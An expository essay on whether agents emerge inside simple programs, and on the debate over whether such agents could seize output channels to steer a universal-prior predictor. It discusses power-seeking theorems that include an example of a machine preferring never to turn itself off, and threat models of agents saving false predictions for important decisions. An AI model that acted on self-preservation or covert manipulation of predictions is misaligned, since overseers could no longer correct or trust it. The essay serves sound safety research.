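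Wolfram then evolved a ten-state program by making random changes and keeping those that didn't lower its score. There are about 10^23 possible ten-state programs, too many to test them all, but evolution found one that eventually beat every two-state opponent and still averaged 0.603 points against three-state opponents. It did this by settling into different groups of states for different opponents. It lost when it had no part suited to an opponent, so it resembles a compact set of fixed responses more than a planner.

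Which strategy wins also depends on the strategies it plays against. In the prisoner's dilemma, a game about cooperation, the strategy "tit for tat" copies its opponent's last move. It has done very well among strategies that people suggested, but it ranked quite low among all the two-state programs. The best two-state program cooperates until its opponent first defects, then defects for ever. To forecast what selection will produce, we therefore need to know the population as well as the rules of the game.

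These programs are too small to be a fair test of whether competition produces agents. Any two of them must eventually settle into a repeating cycle of moves no longer than the product of their numbers of states. For a ten-state program and a three-state one, the cycle is at most 30 moves long.

### Chaitin's provable evolution

Gregory Chaitin wanted a model simple enough for him to prove that evolution by random mutation works. His model, which he calls metabiology, has one organism at a time. The organism is a program that outputs a whole number, and its fitness is the size of that number. A mutation is also a program, which takes the organism as input and outputs a new one. Coin tosses supply the mutation's bits, so short mutations are more likely. The new organism replaces the old one if it outputs a larger number.

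Let BB(N) be the largest number that any program of up to N bits can output. Chaitin compared three ways of reaching it.

| Method | Mutations needed, roughly | For N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best mutation each time | N | 100 |
| Random mutations, keeping improvements | between N² and N³ | 10,000 to 1 million |
| Random search from scratch | 2^N | 1.3 × 10^30 |

The proof uses the fact that the first N digits of Ω determine which programs of up to N bits halt. The organism contains an estimate of Ω that is too low, and uses it to compute a large number. Mutation k adds 2^−k to the estimate. If the new estimate is no higher than Ω, the organism can output a larger number. If the new estimate is too high, the new organism runs forever and has to be rejected.

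Stating the number k takes slightly more than log₂ k bits, so mutation k turns up somewhat less than once in every k tries. Waiting for mutations 1 to N in order therefore takes about 1 + 2 + … + N ≈ N²/2 tries, multiplied by a slowly growing factor. Evolution is much faster than random search because it keeps each correct digit while searching for the next.

The weak point is the rejection step, because rejecting organisms that never halt requires an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no algorithm can. No process inside a computer can have one. The mutations are also much more powerful than biological ones, because a single mutation can rewrite the whole organism by any computable method. This proof would not work if mutations could only change one bit at a time.

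Metabiology is still a valuable, exact example of how much selection can gain by building on earlier success. But the goal and the comparison between organisms are built into the model, and the organisms have no surroundings to act on. Their output can become more complex without limit even though none of them needs to plan.

### Networks of random programs

*Algorithmic Networks* (Abrahão, Wehmuth and Ziviani, 2017) applies similar ideas to a population of programs. Each node of a network runs a randomly generated program, and the aim is for each program to output the largest number it can. The nodes then share their results with their neighbours, and each node adopts the largest number it receives if that is larger than its own.

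Abrahão and colleagues compare the complexity of a node's output in the network with the complexity it could achieve alone. They prove that, on suitable networks, the expected gain tends to infinity as the population grows. A network is suitable if a result can get from any node to any other in a number of steps that grows no faster than the logarithm of the population. The theorem also covers networks whose links change over time.

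The complexity comes from the luckiest random program, and a rough calculation shows that it grows slowly with population size. If coin tosses supply the programs, a population of 2^20, or about a million, has a 63% chance of including the best 20-bit program. The network then spreads that program's result to every node but doesn't improve on it. A billion programs would have about the same chance of including the best 30-bit program. The gain has no limit, but each extra bit requires doubling the population, as in random search.

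These nodes also run on an oracle machine, which returns zero for any program that would never halt. Abrahão and colleagues present their network as a toy model. Their theorem is about the complexity of a number, and it holds whether or not any node contains an agent.

### A threshold that can be calculated in advance

A law that forecasts agents would have to predict them from features of the rule. Physicists make this kind of prediction for phase transitions, such as the freezing of water at a known temperature. *Bifurcations and Phase Transitions in the Origins of Life* (2025) describes a proposal by Vitaly Vanchurin and colleagues that treats the origin of life as a phase transition. Their counterpart to temperature measures the randomness of evolution. As it falls, selection becomes more effective, and a collection of interacting molecules changes into a population of replicators. The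 proposal has the right form for a forecast, but to apply it to a new cellular automaton we would need to calculate both the "temperature" and its critical value from the rule.

For one part of the problem, a calculation of this kind already exists. In 1971, the chemist Manfred Eigen showed that copying errors limit how much information replicators can preserve. In a simple version, a replicator makes W copies before something destroys it, L of its instructions must be exactly right, and each has a probability u of being copied wrongly. Its line can persist only if

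$$W(1-u)^L>1$$

With two copies, the error rate must be below about 1.7% if 40 instructions are essential, and below about 0.17% if 400 are. Someone who knows W, L and u can therefore predict, before running the simulation, that a replicator with a higher error rate will die out. But in most of the systems studied so far, researchers have learned L only by finding replicators and testing which changes they survive. Nobody has derived even a conditional threshold of this kind for agents.

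## Why agents inside a program would seek control of their surroundings and its output

If a program runs long enough to produce agents, we can try to predict what they will do even if we don't know what they want, because some things help with almost any goal. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π and an agent that wants to build pyramids both get further if they survive and have plenty of energy and materials. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom inferred that intelligent agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same means, a thesis called instrumental convergence. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives Bostrom's five such means as self-preservation, keeping one's goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources.

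*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* relies on this thesis to argue that agents come to control most of their world. But agents could also stay small, or stop once they had what they wanted.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of the thesis for agents that collect rewards in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent's world has a finite number of states, each with a fixed reward for every step the agent spends there, and the agent follows the policy with the highest total reward.

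For example, suppose a machine has three states: A, B and off. From A or B, it can stay where it is, switch to the other or turn itself off, but once it is off it can't leave. Its best policy is to go to the state with the highest reward and stay there. If the rewards are 3, 2 and 1 in an unknown order, there are six possible arrangements, and off has the highest reward in two of them. In the other four, the machine does best by never turning itself off. If it had 1,000 states besides off, and every reward were different, off would be best in one of every 1,001 arrangements.

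The proof takes any arrangement of rewards that makes off the best state and swaps the rewards of off and A. A is now the best state, so each arrangement that favours turning off has at least one partner that favours staying on. The general theorem applies when we can fit one set of options inside a larger set by swapping pairs of states. For any choice of rewards, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards then favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

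Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to collect future rewards from there:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\big]$$

R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V*<sub>R</sub>(s) is the highest total reward the agent can collect from s onwards, with each reward multiplied by γ, a number less than 1, for every step of delay. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, and 𝔼<sub>R</sub> averages over the possible rewards. If each reward in the example is a random number between 0 and 1, off has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A and B each have a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers.

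The theorem assumes that the agent acts optimally and sees the whole state of its world. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the optimality assumption and extends the result to any decision procedure that depends only on the expected utility of the outcomes. This matters for emergence because agents that evolved in a program would probably be far from optimal. In the original paper, Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, the stronger claim that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

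### Objections to the count

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that we can reverse the theorem's conclusion by redefining the states. If we replace the off state with Dreamland, a large set of connected states that the agent can enter but never leave, the agent there does nothing except count sheep. If Dreamland has 1,000 states and the rewards are random, the best state is in Dreamland 99.8% of the time, so a patient agent will nearly always go there. One could reply that a sensible agent would see that all these states are much the same, but then the number of states is not a good guide to what agents want.

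This objection is serious for a cellular automaton, where the obvious way to count states is to count arrangements of cells. Far more arrangements look like debris than like a city or a machine, so if each arrangement gets its own random reward, most agents will want to end up with some particular arrangement of debris. They might still seek control in order to produce it, but the theorem's prediction about where they end up depends on how finely we describe their world.

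Thorstad also objects that an agent pursues its own goals, not rearrangements of them. The fact that most rearrangements favour staying on helps us predict what the agent will do only if it could easily have had any of those goals. Nor does it show how far the agent will go to stay on. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too.

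Gallow's main criticism is that something can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become one because it takes a long time and they might fail. To find out what agents would pursue, Gallow draws their desires at random, giving each possible history of the world an independent value from a distribution that is symmetric around a common average.

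In a single choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one. Suppose the machine can turn itself off or stay on, and if it stays on, a coin toss puts it permanently in A or B. Staying on has two possible results and turning off has only one, but the machine is equally likely to prefer either, because the average of two random values is as likely to be below a third random value as above it. If the machine can choose between A and B itself, the probability that it prefers to stay on rises to 2/3. Having more possible futures therefore makes an act more likely to be preferred only if the agent can choose among them.

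Gallow finds that, even if we know nothing about an agent's desires, its choices are biased towards acts that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or allow more choices later. These biases can be weak. Suppose two acts have guaranteed results, while a third leads to one of two results with equal probability. If the values of the results follow a normal distribution, the third act is best about 30% of the time, compared with 33% without the bias. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better cognition, technology or resources. A new and disruptive agent might even leave more to chance by staying alive than by dying.

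Philosophers also disagree about whether agents would keep their goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require them to. Gallow's result is compatible with this, because it describes a bias towards keeping goals, which is weaker than a requirement. The answer matters for agents in a long-running program because their plans might take billions of years to carry out.

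### What we can predict without knowing the goals

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis but finds that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. Suppose one door lets an agent pick any of three outcomes. Behind another, a fair coin toss determines whether the agent can pick any of ten outcomes or must accept a single fixed one. If each outcome's value is a random number between 0 and 1, the first door is better on average, at 0.75 against 0.70. But if the agent cares about only one outcome, equally likely to be any of 100, the second door is better, with a 5.5% chance of success against 3%.

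One set of options clearly ranks above another when it includes everything in the other and more. No goal can make the larger set worse, provided the agent gives up nothing to have it and doesn't mind how it gets what it wants. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome, so its set of options includes every other set. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be a better guide to agents that have a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. In a simulated world, these would be agents with no serious rivals and plenty of time.

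A theory of emergence could use this part of the argument without knowing any agent's goals. It could also use selection, which the arguments about random desires leave out. Suppose 1,000 civilisations in a cellular automaton each start with a square of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. Only one wants to expand, and it extends its border by one cell on every side every ten steps. If nothing stops it, after a million steps it holds about 98% of all occupied cells. So even if most civilisations have no wish to expand, a typical occupied cell may well belong to one that does.

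### Output channels

Agents that control most of their world may also control the program's output channel, the rule for reading bits out of that world. A program that runs the Game of Life could print the state of a single cell at regular intervals, or whether the total number of live cells is odd or even. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives an example from our own universe, where anyone able to put iron on the Moon or remove it could choose the bits: starting in the year 2100, print 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon, and 0 if there isn't.

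This gives the agents a reason to care about such features if someone elsewhere makes decisions using the universal prior. That person collects data, such as the bits from a camera, and predicts what comes next using the programs whose output has matched the data so far. If the agents' program is one of them, the agents can influence the next prediction and therefore the decision.

Suppose the camera has produced 0110, and the agents want the person to expect a 1 next. They arrange their world so that the channel outputs 01101. The first four bits match the camera's record, so their program remains a possible explanation of it, and the fifth leads the person to expect a 1. To influence a real decision, they would have to match a very long record and depart from it only when the prediction affected that decision.

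### A civilisation that discovers its own program

In Christiano's story of the 22-state Turing machine, a civilisation attempts this after its scientists discover how simple their physics is. They have simulated vast numbers of other civilisations and know which models of computation these invent. Perhaps one civilisation in a million uses something equivalent to Turing machines. Nothing about Turing machines seems especially profound to the scientists, so they suspect that their universe matters partly because somebody else might use a prior that gives it a high weight. They then proceed roughly as follows:

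1. They study the civilisations that might use such a prior, what data these feed into it and which decisions depend on the predictions.
2. They list the ways in which a machine like theirs could produce output, and estimate how simple each one is.
3. They discard the channels they can't control, such as those that would have produced a great many bits before anyone was alive.
4. They choose the data they want to imitate, giving more weight to important decisions.
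5. They write those data into the features that the remaining channels would read.

The last step could involve enormous engineering projects, though the civilisation would never find out whether they worked. It might run physics experiments at energies that never occur in nature, arrange matter in clumps the size of stars, or build a quadrillion cameras. If its universe were a cellular automaton that started from a single live cell, that cell's location would be an obvious target, because a program can specify it in very few bits.

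Agents cannot control every simple channel. One that reads a cell from step zero will have produced a long string of bits before any agents exist. But large numbers can have short descriptions, so a channel that starts at step 10^100 takes only a little more space to specify than one that starts at step zero. Speed could be another obstacle, because there may be no machine in Life that can set a cell to any chosen value at every step. Agents could work out their message beforehand and send it quickly later, or use a slower channel if the physics of their world rules out fast control.

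### Cohen's argument that the channel is unknowable

Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, objected that the inhabitants can't know which features of their world determine the output. He imagines a Turing machine with one tape for random input, several work tapes that contain the simulated world, and an output tape. The machine writes on the output tape but never reads it, so nothing written there can affect the world or give its inhabitants any evidence.

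Suppose that such a machine has ten internal states and reads one bit from each of two work tapes and the input tape. There are then 80 situations it can be in. In each, it can write 0, write 1 or write nothing, so there are 3^80 possible output rules, about 10^38. Even if the inhabitants know everything else about the machine, these rules may all look equally likely to them. Let q(X) be the probability with which they act on the guess that rule X is the real one. However intelligent they are,

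$$\mathbb{E}[\log_2 q(X)]\le -H(X)$$

where H(X) is the entropy of the rule, in this case about 127 bits. Working out which part of the machine matters most to their own world gives them no advantage, because the output rule has no connection with it.

Christiano accepted the inequality but denied that it rules out influence. Cohen had pointed out that for every rule that prints a 1, an equally likely rule prints a 0. This doesn't make the agents as likely to push a prediction the wrong way as the right way, because a program whose channel reverses every bit is rejected before it can make the wrong prediction. If the agents' message is 01101, that program prints 10010, and anyone who has seen 0110 rejects it at the first bit. Reversed channels halve the agents' weight, but they don't cancel the influence of the other channels.

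Christiano also argued that the agents don't have to guess a single output rule. They can ignore every channel that nobody could control and write to many of the others at once. Their probability of success doesn't need to be high, only higher than that of the rule that reads the camera. None of the 3^80 rules in Cohen's example would print the data from a camera inside the simulated world. To read a hard drive in a world made of Life cells, a program would need a lot of extra code to follow one irregular, moving pattern. The agents would write to locations that a Turing machine could easily find, whereas people put cameras where they are useful, without considering how easy they are to find.

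An example with invented numbers shows how both sides can be partly right. Suppose that the agents' world and the camera's world are equally simple, and that each has a million equally likely output rules. In the camera's world, one rule reads the camera. In the agents' world, 900,000 rules are beyond anyone's control, but the agents write their data where 50 of the remaining 100,000 will read them, and half of those 50 read the bits the right way round. The entropy of the rule is about 20 bits in both worlds. The agents succeed with a probability of only 25 in a million, but this is 25 times the probability of reading the camera.

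The advantage disappears if the agents have to imitate too many data streams. If they divide the same effort among 1,000 decision-makers, each one's data get only 1/40 of the weight that the camera's rule gives them. Christiano counts this division as a penalty equal to the logarithm of the number of predictions the agents want to influence, about 10 bits here. The total weight of such agents in the prior depends on the real values of these numbers, which nobody knows.

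Cohen later softened the claim of total ignorance. If the inhabitants write a particular string of 1,000 bits somewhere in their world, they make that string more likely to appear in the output, because the output is probably related to the world in a simple way. Cohen still thought this gave them very limited and imprecise control. The inequality therefore limits how much weight the agents can gain, but it doesn't show that the camera gets more.

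### Acting with a probability of 1%

The civilisation in Christiano's story may not want to spend much on a project that never gives it any feedback. It could make the attempt depend on some random physical event, and go ahead only with a probability of 1%. The expected cost in resources falls by a factor of 100. If programs that contain such a civilisation and a suitable channel have a weight of 2^−ℓ, the part in which the attempt goes ahead has a weight of

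$$\frac{2^{-\ell}}{100}=2^{-(\ell+\log_2 100)}\approx 2^{-(\ell+6.6)}$$

Acting only 1% of the time is therefore equivalent to making the program about 7 bits longer, which is very little if rival programs are hundreds of bits longer.

Cohen replied that sensible agents don't behave like this. If a $100 pair of shoes is too expensive, buying it with a probability of 1% lowers the expected price to $1, but also lowers the chance of getting the shoes to 1%. The same applies to guesses about the output rule. Suppose one option yields 0.9 for certain, and another yields 0 or 1 with equal probability. A sensible agent takes the first rather than tossing a coin and then acting as if it had learned that the second yields 1. Such gambles can be worthwhile for an agent that will learn from the result, but these agents never will. Cohen concluded that the story needs a few extra bits at every step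 to override the agents' good sense, until their pursuit of goals contributes almost nothing to the explanation.

Christiano answered that influence, unlike a chance of getting shoes, isn't proportional to weight. The decision-maker's beliefs depend on the agents' share of the total weight of all programs that fit the data. The table shows this share for two starting positions. In the first, the agents have 1,000 times the weight of the intended generator, the program we would expect to explain the data. In the second, the two weights are equal.

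| Probability of acting | Share if the agents start 1,000 times ahead | Share if they start level |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 50% | 99.8% | 33% |
| 1% | 91% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.1% |

Agents that act only 1% of the time avoid 99% of the penalty for acting. They keep most of their influence if they start with a large lead, but only about a fiftieth of it if they start level, which makes Cohen's comparison with the shoes nearly right. Christiano's reply therefore works only if the agents start with a large enough lead.

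### Whether the agents would bother

Studying other universes well enough to influence them would take a huge amount of computation. The universal prior doesn't penalise long running times, but the agents would still have a reason to limit the computation, since they could use it for something else they value. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that the amount needed depends little on how many universes the agents try to influence, and that they could influence many. This is less convincing if a good imitation depends on small historical details, because the agents would then need a very precise simulation of each universe.

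Other civilisations might be pushing the same prediction in the opposite direction. If 100 of them have equal weight and different aims, they could expect to cancel one another out and decide not to try. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggests that each could act with a probability of 1%, which would give each a hundredth of the influence on average. Christiano also expects rivals to bargain early in their histories to avoid wasting resources on the contest.

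Cohen also raised the worry that the inhabitants would fear for their survival. If they believed that somebody was running their world only because its output kept matching some data, they would think a deliberate mistake could end it. Most would then prefer to leave the output alone, and would try to stop anyone from interfering with it. Christiano replied that nobody is running the programs, because the universal prior is uncomputable and a real decision-maker could only reason about what the prior would predict. The same civilisation also appears in infinitely many programs with different output rules, and a wrong bit in one reduces that program's influence but kills nobody.

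This reply makes the motive harder to explain. If the decision-maker never runs the agents' program, the agents can't causally affect the decision. Their choices matter only if the decision-maker's reasoning accurately reflects what they would do. Christiano suggests that a decision-maker might simulate the early history of some civilisations to see whether they commit to such a plan. A civilisation that committed early enough would then have an ordinary causal reason to do so, because the simulation could reveal its commitment. Christiano is mainly unsure whether any advanced civilisation would find such reasons strong enough to act on. If none did, the plan would not affect the prior, however many channels the agents could control.

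## Whether such agents could shift the predictions of the universal prior

Even if a civilisation inside a short program wants to influence a decision elsewhere and controls a simple output channel, its success depends on how much weight its program has compared with the other programs that fit the decision-maker's data. In a 2018 clarification of Christiano's argument, Vlad Mikulik compared the programs by length. For some strings, he argued, a program containing a reasoner who chooses to output the string is shorter than the intended generator, the program we would expect to explain it. Most of the string's probability then comes from the program containing the reasoner. LessWrong's index page *malign prior arguments* lists further essays on the question up to 2025, and they reach different conclusions.

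### The argument step by step

For data from a camera, the malign prior argument runs as follows:

1. Someone makes an important decision by asking what the universal prior predicts after a data string x from the camera.
2. The intended generator for x is long, because it has to specify where in the universe the camera is.
3. Some program produces agents who want to influence this decision and who control an output channel.
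4. The agents work out x and write it to the channel, followed by whatever they want the decision-maker to expect next.
5. The program and the channel together take fewer bits to describe than the intended generator.

The prediction after x then mostly reflects what the agents want. Christiano and Cohen disagree about the agents' motive and about finding the channel, which bears on steps 3 and 4. Even if Christiano is right about both, step 5 may be false.

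*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* defends step 5 by arguing that the agents' program contains no instruction for when to depart from the camera's data. The agents' departure follows from their own decision, just as the rest of their history follows from the laws of their world. The objection to step 5 is that a program that copies the data for a trillion bits and then departs from them seems to need everything in the intended generator, plus an instruction to depart at the right place. That would be correct if someone had to write the instruction into the program, since a number up to a trillion can take 40 bits.

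This also explains how agents could make bizarre predictions probable. Suppose the camera is filming the Moon, and consider a video in which the Moon turns green next Tuesday. An intended generator for that video would need ordinary physics plus a long description of the exception. Agents who want the decision-maker to expect a green Moon can choose to output the same video. Mikulik argues that when the intended generator is long, a program containing agents could easily be shorter.

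### A comparison in bits

If two programs both fit the data, their lengths determine the odds between them:

$$\frac{\text{weight of the agents' program}}{\text{weight of the intended generator}}=2^{\,L_{\text{intended}}-L_{\text{agents}}}$$

The numbers in the table are illustrative. The camera is on one of 10^24 planets, on one of about 5 × 10^14 square metres of surface, and starts at some second in the planet's 4.5 billion years. The other figures are invented.

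| Part of the description | Intended generator | Program with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state of the universe | 200 bits | 200 bits |
| Which planet | 80 bits | – |
| Which square metre | 49 bits | – |
| Which second | 57 bits | – |
| How to read the camera's electronics | 100 bits | – |
| A channel the agents can control | – | 150 bits |
| The agents try, with a probability of 1% | – | 7 bits |
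| They imitate this data stream out of a million | – | 20 bits |
| Total | 486 bits | 377 bits |

The agents' program has a 109-bit advantage over the intended generator, so its weight is about 6 × 10^32 times as large. This advantage comes entirely from the 286 bits needed to find and read the camera. If a channel the agents could control took 259 bits instead of 150, the two programs would have equal weight. Random noise in the camera doesn't affect the comparison, because each unpredictable bit lowers both weights by the same factor.

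*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* estimates that the agents have much more room. Xu suggests that the data behind an important decision would contain at least a million bytes, so any program that fits them would be at least that long. The agents' universe might take only 16 bytes, which would leave almost a million for other details. But a short program can print a long string, so a program that fits the data can be much shorter than the data. If the 486-bit generator in the table prints a million bytes of data, the agents have to produce the same data in fewer than 486 bits. Xu acknowledges a problem with the order of reasoning in the estimate.

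### Aiming only at important decisions

The intended generator has to pick out the camera from all the places and times in its universe. The agents choose from a smaller set, because they care only about places where someone uses the universal prior to make an important decision. They find these places by studying other universes, so their program doesn't need to define "important". In the discussion of Mikulik's essay, Christiano remarked that a robot's camera is no simpler to describe than any other place on Earth, just more important. He calls the agents' saving the anthropic update, and it comes to about 50 bits if only one string in a quadrillion is worth influencing.

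The agents can also target only decision-makers whose universal machine makes the agents' own world especially simple. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses such a machine, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. Ignoring all the others saves 20 to 30 bits for the machine and 10 for the decision. Xu also describes a possible defence, in which the decision-maker picks the universal machine using very precise historical data. The agents would then need a computationally demanding simulation to find out which machine it is. They might lose the 20 to 30 bits, unless they have computing power to spare or coordinate with agents in other universes.

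Christiano gives a mathematical reason to expect the saving to be large. Let q be the distribution of the data streams behind important decisions, weighted by importance. Agents who know q can draw the stream they imitate from it. For any rival distribution r,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[\log_2 q(x)-\log_2 r(x)\big]\ge 0$$

so no rival does better on average across those decisions. A rival can still do much better on one particular decision, for instance one that the agents have overlooked. The agents also have to know q, and a civilisation that has studied other universes for a billion years might still have only a rough idea of it.

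A program without any agents could use the same trick. Cohen proposed one that runs many universes, looks for places where somebody uses the universal prior to make an important decision, and prints the data from there. This program would never depart from the data on purpose. Christiano objected that it would have to contain a description of the universal prior, and that describing even a simple model of computation within itself takes more bits than describing the simplest universes. Cohen thought the agents' program had the same difficulty, because a world that organises itself into advanced life needs machinery at least as rich as one that organises itself into a computer.

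In *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Cohen estimated this numerically. Cohen thought each estimate had a 50% chance of falling within the range beside it after an hour's work.

| What the program has to achieve | Cohen's estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 bits | 10–50 |
| The channel has not yet produced any output | 18 bits | 10–30 |
| The agents guess and control a channel | 25 bits | 15–60 |
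| They decide to imitate important data | 15 bits | 8–35 |
| They later make a false prediction on purpose | 5 bits | 1–12 |
| Total with agents | 81 bits | |
| Find important data without agents | 30 bits | 18–100 |

Cohen first estimated the third item at 40 bits, then lowered the estimate after Christiano replied. The agents are still 51 bits behind, so a program without agents has about two quadrillion times their weight.

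Together, the 15 bits and the 5 bits imply that only about one civilisation in a million tries to influence the prior, which Christiano found surprisingly low but not indefensible. Christiano also thought that the agents' side of the comparison should include a search. Instead of producing one civilisation that has to guess the right channel, a program could run many universes and look for messages that agents had deliberately made easy to find. Christiano considered this much simpler to specify than a search for important decisions. Cohen's first impression was that the two searches would be within 8 to 15 bits of each other. If so, the agents could be anywhere from about 10 bits ahead to 35 bits behind. Since a single item has a range of 82 bits, the estimate can't show which side is ahead.

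### Solomonoff's error bound

The malign prior argument appears to conflict with a theorem. The universal prior is supposed to be an excellent predictor, and Solomonoff proved a limit on its total error. Suppose the intended generator has length ℓ and prints the true data x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. Because the generator is one of the programs in the sum that defines M, the whole string always has a probability of at least 2^−ℓ. That probability is the product of the predictions for each bit, so however long the data,

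$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}-\log_2 M(x_t\mid x_1\ldots x_{t-1})\le \ell$$

With the 486-bit generator, the prior can give the true next bit a probability of one half or less at most 486 times, even in a trillion predictions. For random data from a computable process μ, the corresponding bound is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(M(1\mid x_1\ldots x_{t-1})-\mu(1\mid x_1\ldots x_{t-1})\big)^2\Big]\le\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

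where K(μ) is the description length of the process. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning among several agents, states the practical consequence: after enough observations, the universal prior predicts accurately, provided that a computable process generates the data.

The bound limits the agents' influence without ruling it out, because each false prediction reduces their 109-bit lead. If 99.9% of their weight backs a false prediction and the rest backs the truth, the decision-maker assigns the false bit a probability of 99.9%. When the true bit arrives, the agents lose all but a thousandth of their weight, or 10 bits of their lead. They can do this about ten times before the intended generator catches up. If they put all their weight behind a false prediction, they can do it only once. Ten false predictions hardly matter to someone who forecasts the weather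 every day, but they could matter a great deal if the agents target the ten most important decisions.

### Decisions without feedback

In a review of Xu's essay, John Wentworth used the error bound to argue that in any computable world, agents who want to keep their influence must eventually stop making false predictions. Enough data before the first decision should therefore remove the problem, although nobody can calculate how much is enough.

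The bound requires the data to come from a computable process, and this condition can fail if the data depend on the universal prior's own predictions. If someone with access to the prior always chooses the bit to which the prior assigns lower probability, every prediction is wrong and the total error grows without limit. A less contrived case is a decision-maker whose actions affect what the camera records next. Wentworth concluded that agents can keep their influence only where such feedback loops exist or where the world contains other users of the prior. Researchers already knew that the universal prior performs badly in those situations. Wentworth expected a better theory of predictors that are part of the world they predict to solve the problem of malign agents too.

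Christiano replied that the agents can limit their false predictions to cases where nobody will find out. Suppose a decision-maker asks what would happen under each of two plans and then carries out one. The camera never records the results of the rejected plan, so the agents can make it look disastrous without losing any weight. One false prediction is also enough if the decision is irreversible. Christiano agreed that the agents would not matter if the decision-maker got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from mistakes.

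Wentworth preferred this account to the original, but interpreted feedback as the ability to tell which answer is right. With that ability, a decision-maker could include examples of every kind of decision in the data beforehand. Christiano answered that the decision-maker would also have to identify the dangerous cases in advance, because there might be no chance to recover from the first mistake. The error bound does not help with this, since it limits the total error but not when errors occur.

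The same disagreement came up in the discussion under Cole Wyeth's essay *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). One reader proposed a computable version of the universal prior that includes only programs up to a fixed length and running time, and that satisfies a similar error bound relative to any predictor within those limits. Another reader replied that a program with goals of its own can also have a very low average error and save its false predictions for when they serve those goals. This reader offered about $400 for an essay explaining how error bounds could rule out such programs.

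### Imitating someone who uses an uncomputable prior

In 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist objected that the agents can't do the research the argument requires. No algorithm can compute the universal prior, so agents inside a program can't simulate anyone who uses it. They can only simulate people who use a computable substitute. But anyone who wants an answer within a reasonable time will choose a substitute that favours fast programs, as the speed prior does. The agents' program is short but extremely slow, because it has to simulate a whole universe, including galaxies irrelevant to the prediction. The agents therefore have almost no influence over the priors people use, although they do influence the universal prior, whose users they can't study.

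Nostalgebraist also described a timing problem that arises if the agents simulate a decision-maker whose method involves running the agents' own program. The copy of the agents inside the simulation runs more slowly than the agents themselves, because the computer also has to simulate everything around it. By the time the simulation reaches the moment when the decision-maker reads the channel, that moment is already in the agents' past, so they can't change what they wrote.

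Several readers replied that the agents need only an approximate understanding. One compared them to one of ten experts advising a government, who can guess which signals the government will trust and where the other nine are weak without building a copy of the government. A chess program faces a similar regress, since its opponent is also considering the program's moves, but it can play well even if it treats moves far ahead as random. The same reader disputed that practical methods must favour speed, noting that physicists accept laws that would take enormous computation to simulate exactly.

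Nostalgebraist accepted that approximations often work but gave an example from physics where a small error has a large effect. Air has very little viscosity, but a model of an aircraft wing that omits viscosity also omits the thin layer of slow air at the surface and gets the forces on the wing badly wrong. The agents' approximation of the prior would contain approximate agents who use an even cruder approximation, and the errors might grow from level to level.

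One way to avoid the regress is to use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can query about one another's output and that answers at random when any definite answer would contradict itself. A critic thought that agents who relied on such a device would send random noise. The reply was that if only two of 2^100 possible actions are consistent with everyone's expectations, the decision-maker still learns 99 bits about what the agents will do. Both sides agreed that the question needs a formal model.

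The point about speed is a good reason to doubt that malign agents would affect any prediction method people actually run. It is weaker against Christiano's version, in which the decision-maker reasons about what the true prior would predict, without ever running an approximation. The agents then have to anticipate that reasoning, which may be much easier than simulating the prior. Mikulik, however, suspected that hardly anyone would make decisions this way, except perhaps an AI that reasoned naively about the universal prior.

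### Hypotheses about a single observer

Kosoy disagrees that the weakness is specific to the universal prior. The summoned being in Kosoy's story about metacosmology lives in a world with simple laws, which give it no reason to think it is in a simulation. But a simulation would explain why it is itself and not someone else, because simulators who wanted to influence an important decision would simulate whoever makes it. The being concludes that it is probably in a simulation and starts to serve the simulators.

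According to Kosoy, any reasoner is vulnerable to this if it prefers simple explanations, can work out what simulators would want, and has hypotheses that are directly about its own observations. Kosoy calls the last feature cartesianism, after Descartes's separation of the mind from the physical world. A cartesian hypothesis needs a bridge rule, which connects the state of the world to what the observer sees. In the table, the bridge rule for the camera takes 286 bits, and the agents gain their lead by providing a shorter one. A penalty on running time would not remove this advantage, so Kosoy expects speed priors and neural networks to have the same weakness.

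Kosoy's remedy is called infra-Bayesian physicalism. The "infra-Bayesian" part deals with worlds too complicated for any of the reasoner's hypotheses to describe exactly. AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) discusses a stream of bits in which the reasoner understands only the even-numbered ones. An ordinary hypothesis might treat each odd-numbered bit as a fair coin toss, which would be wrong if only one-third of them were ones. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe the even-numbered bits correctly while allowing a whole set of probabilities for the odd-numbered ones.

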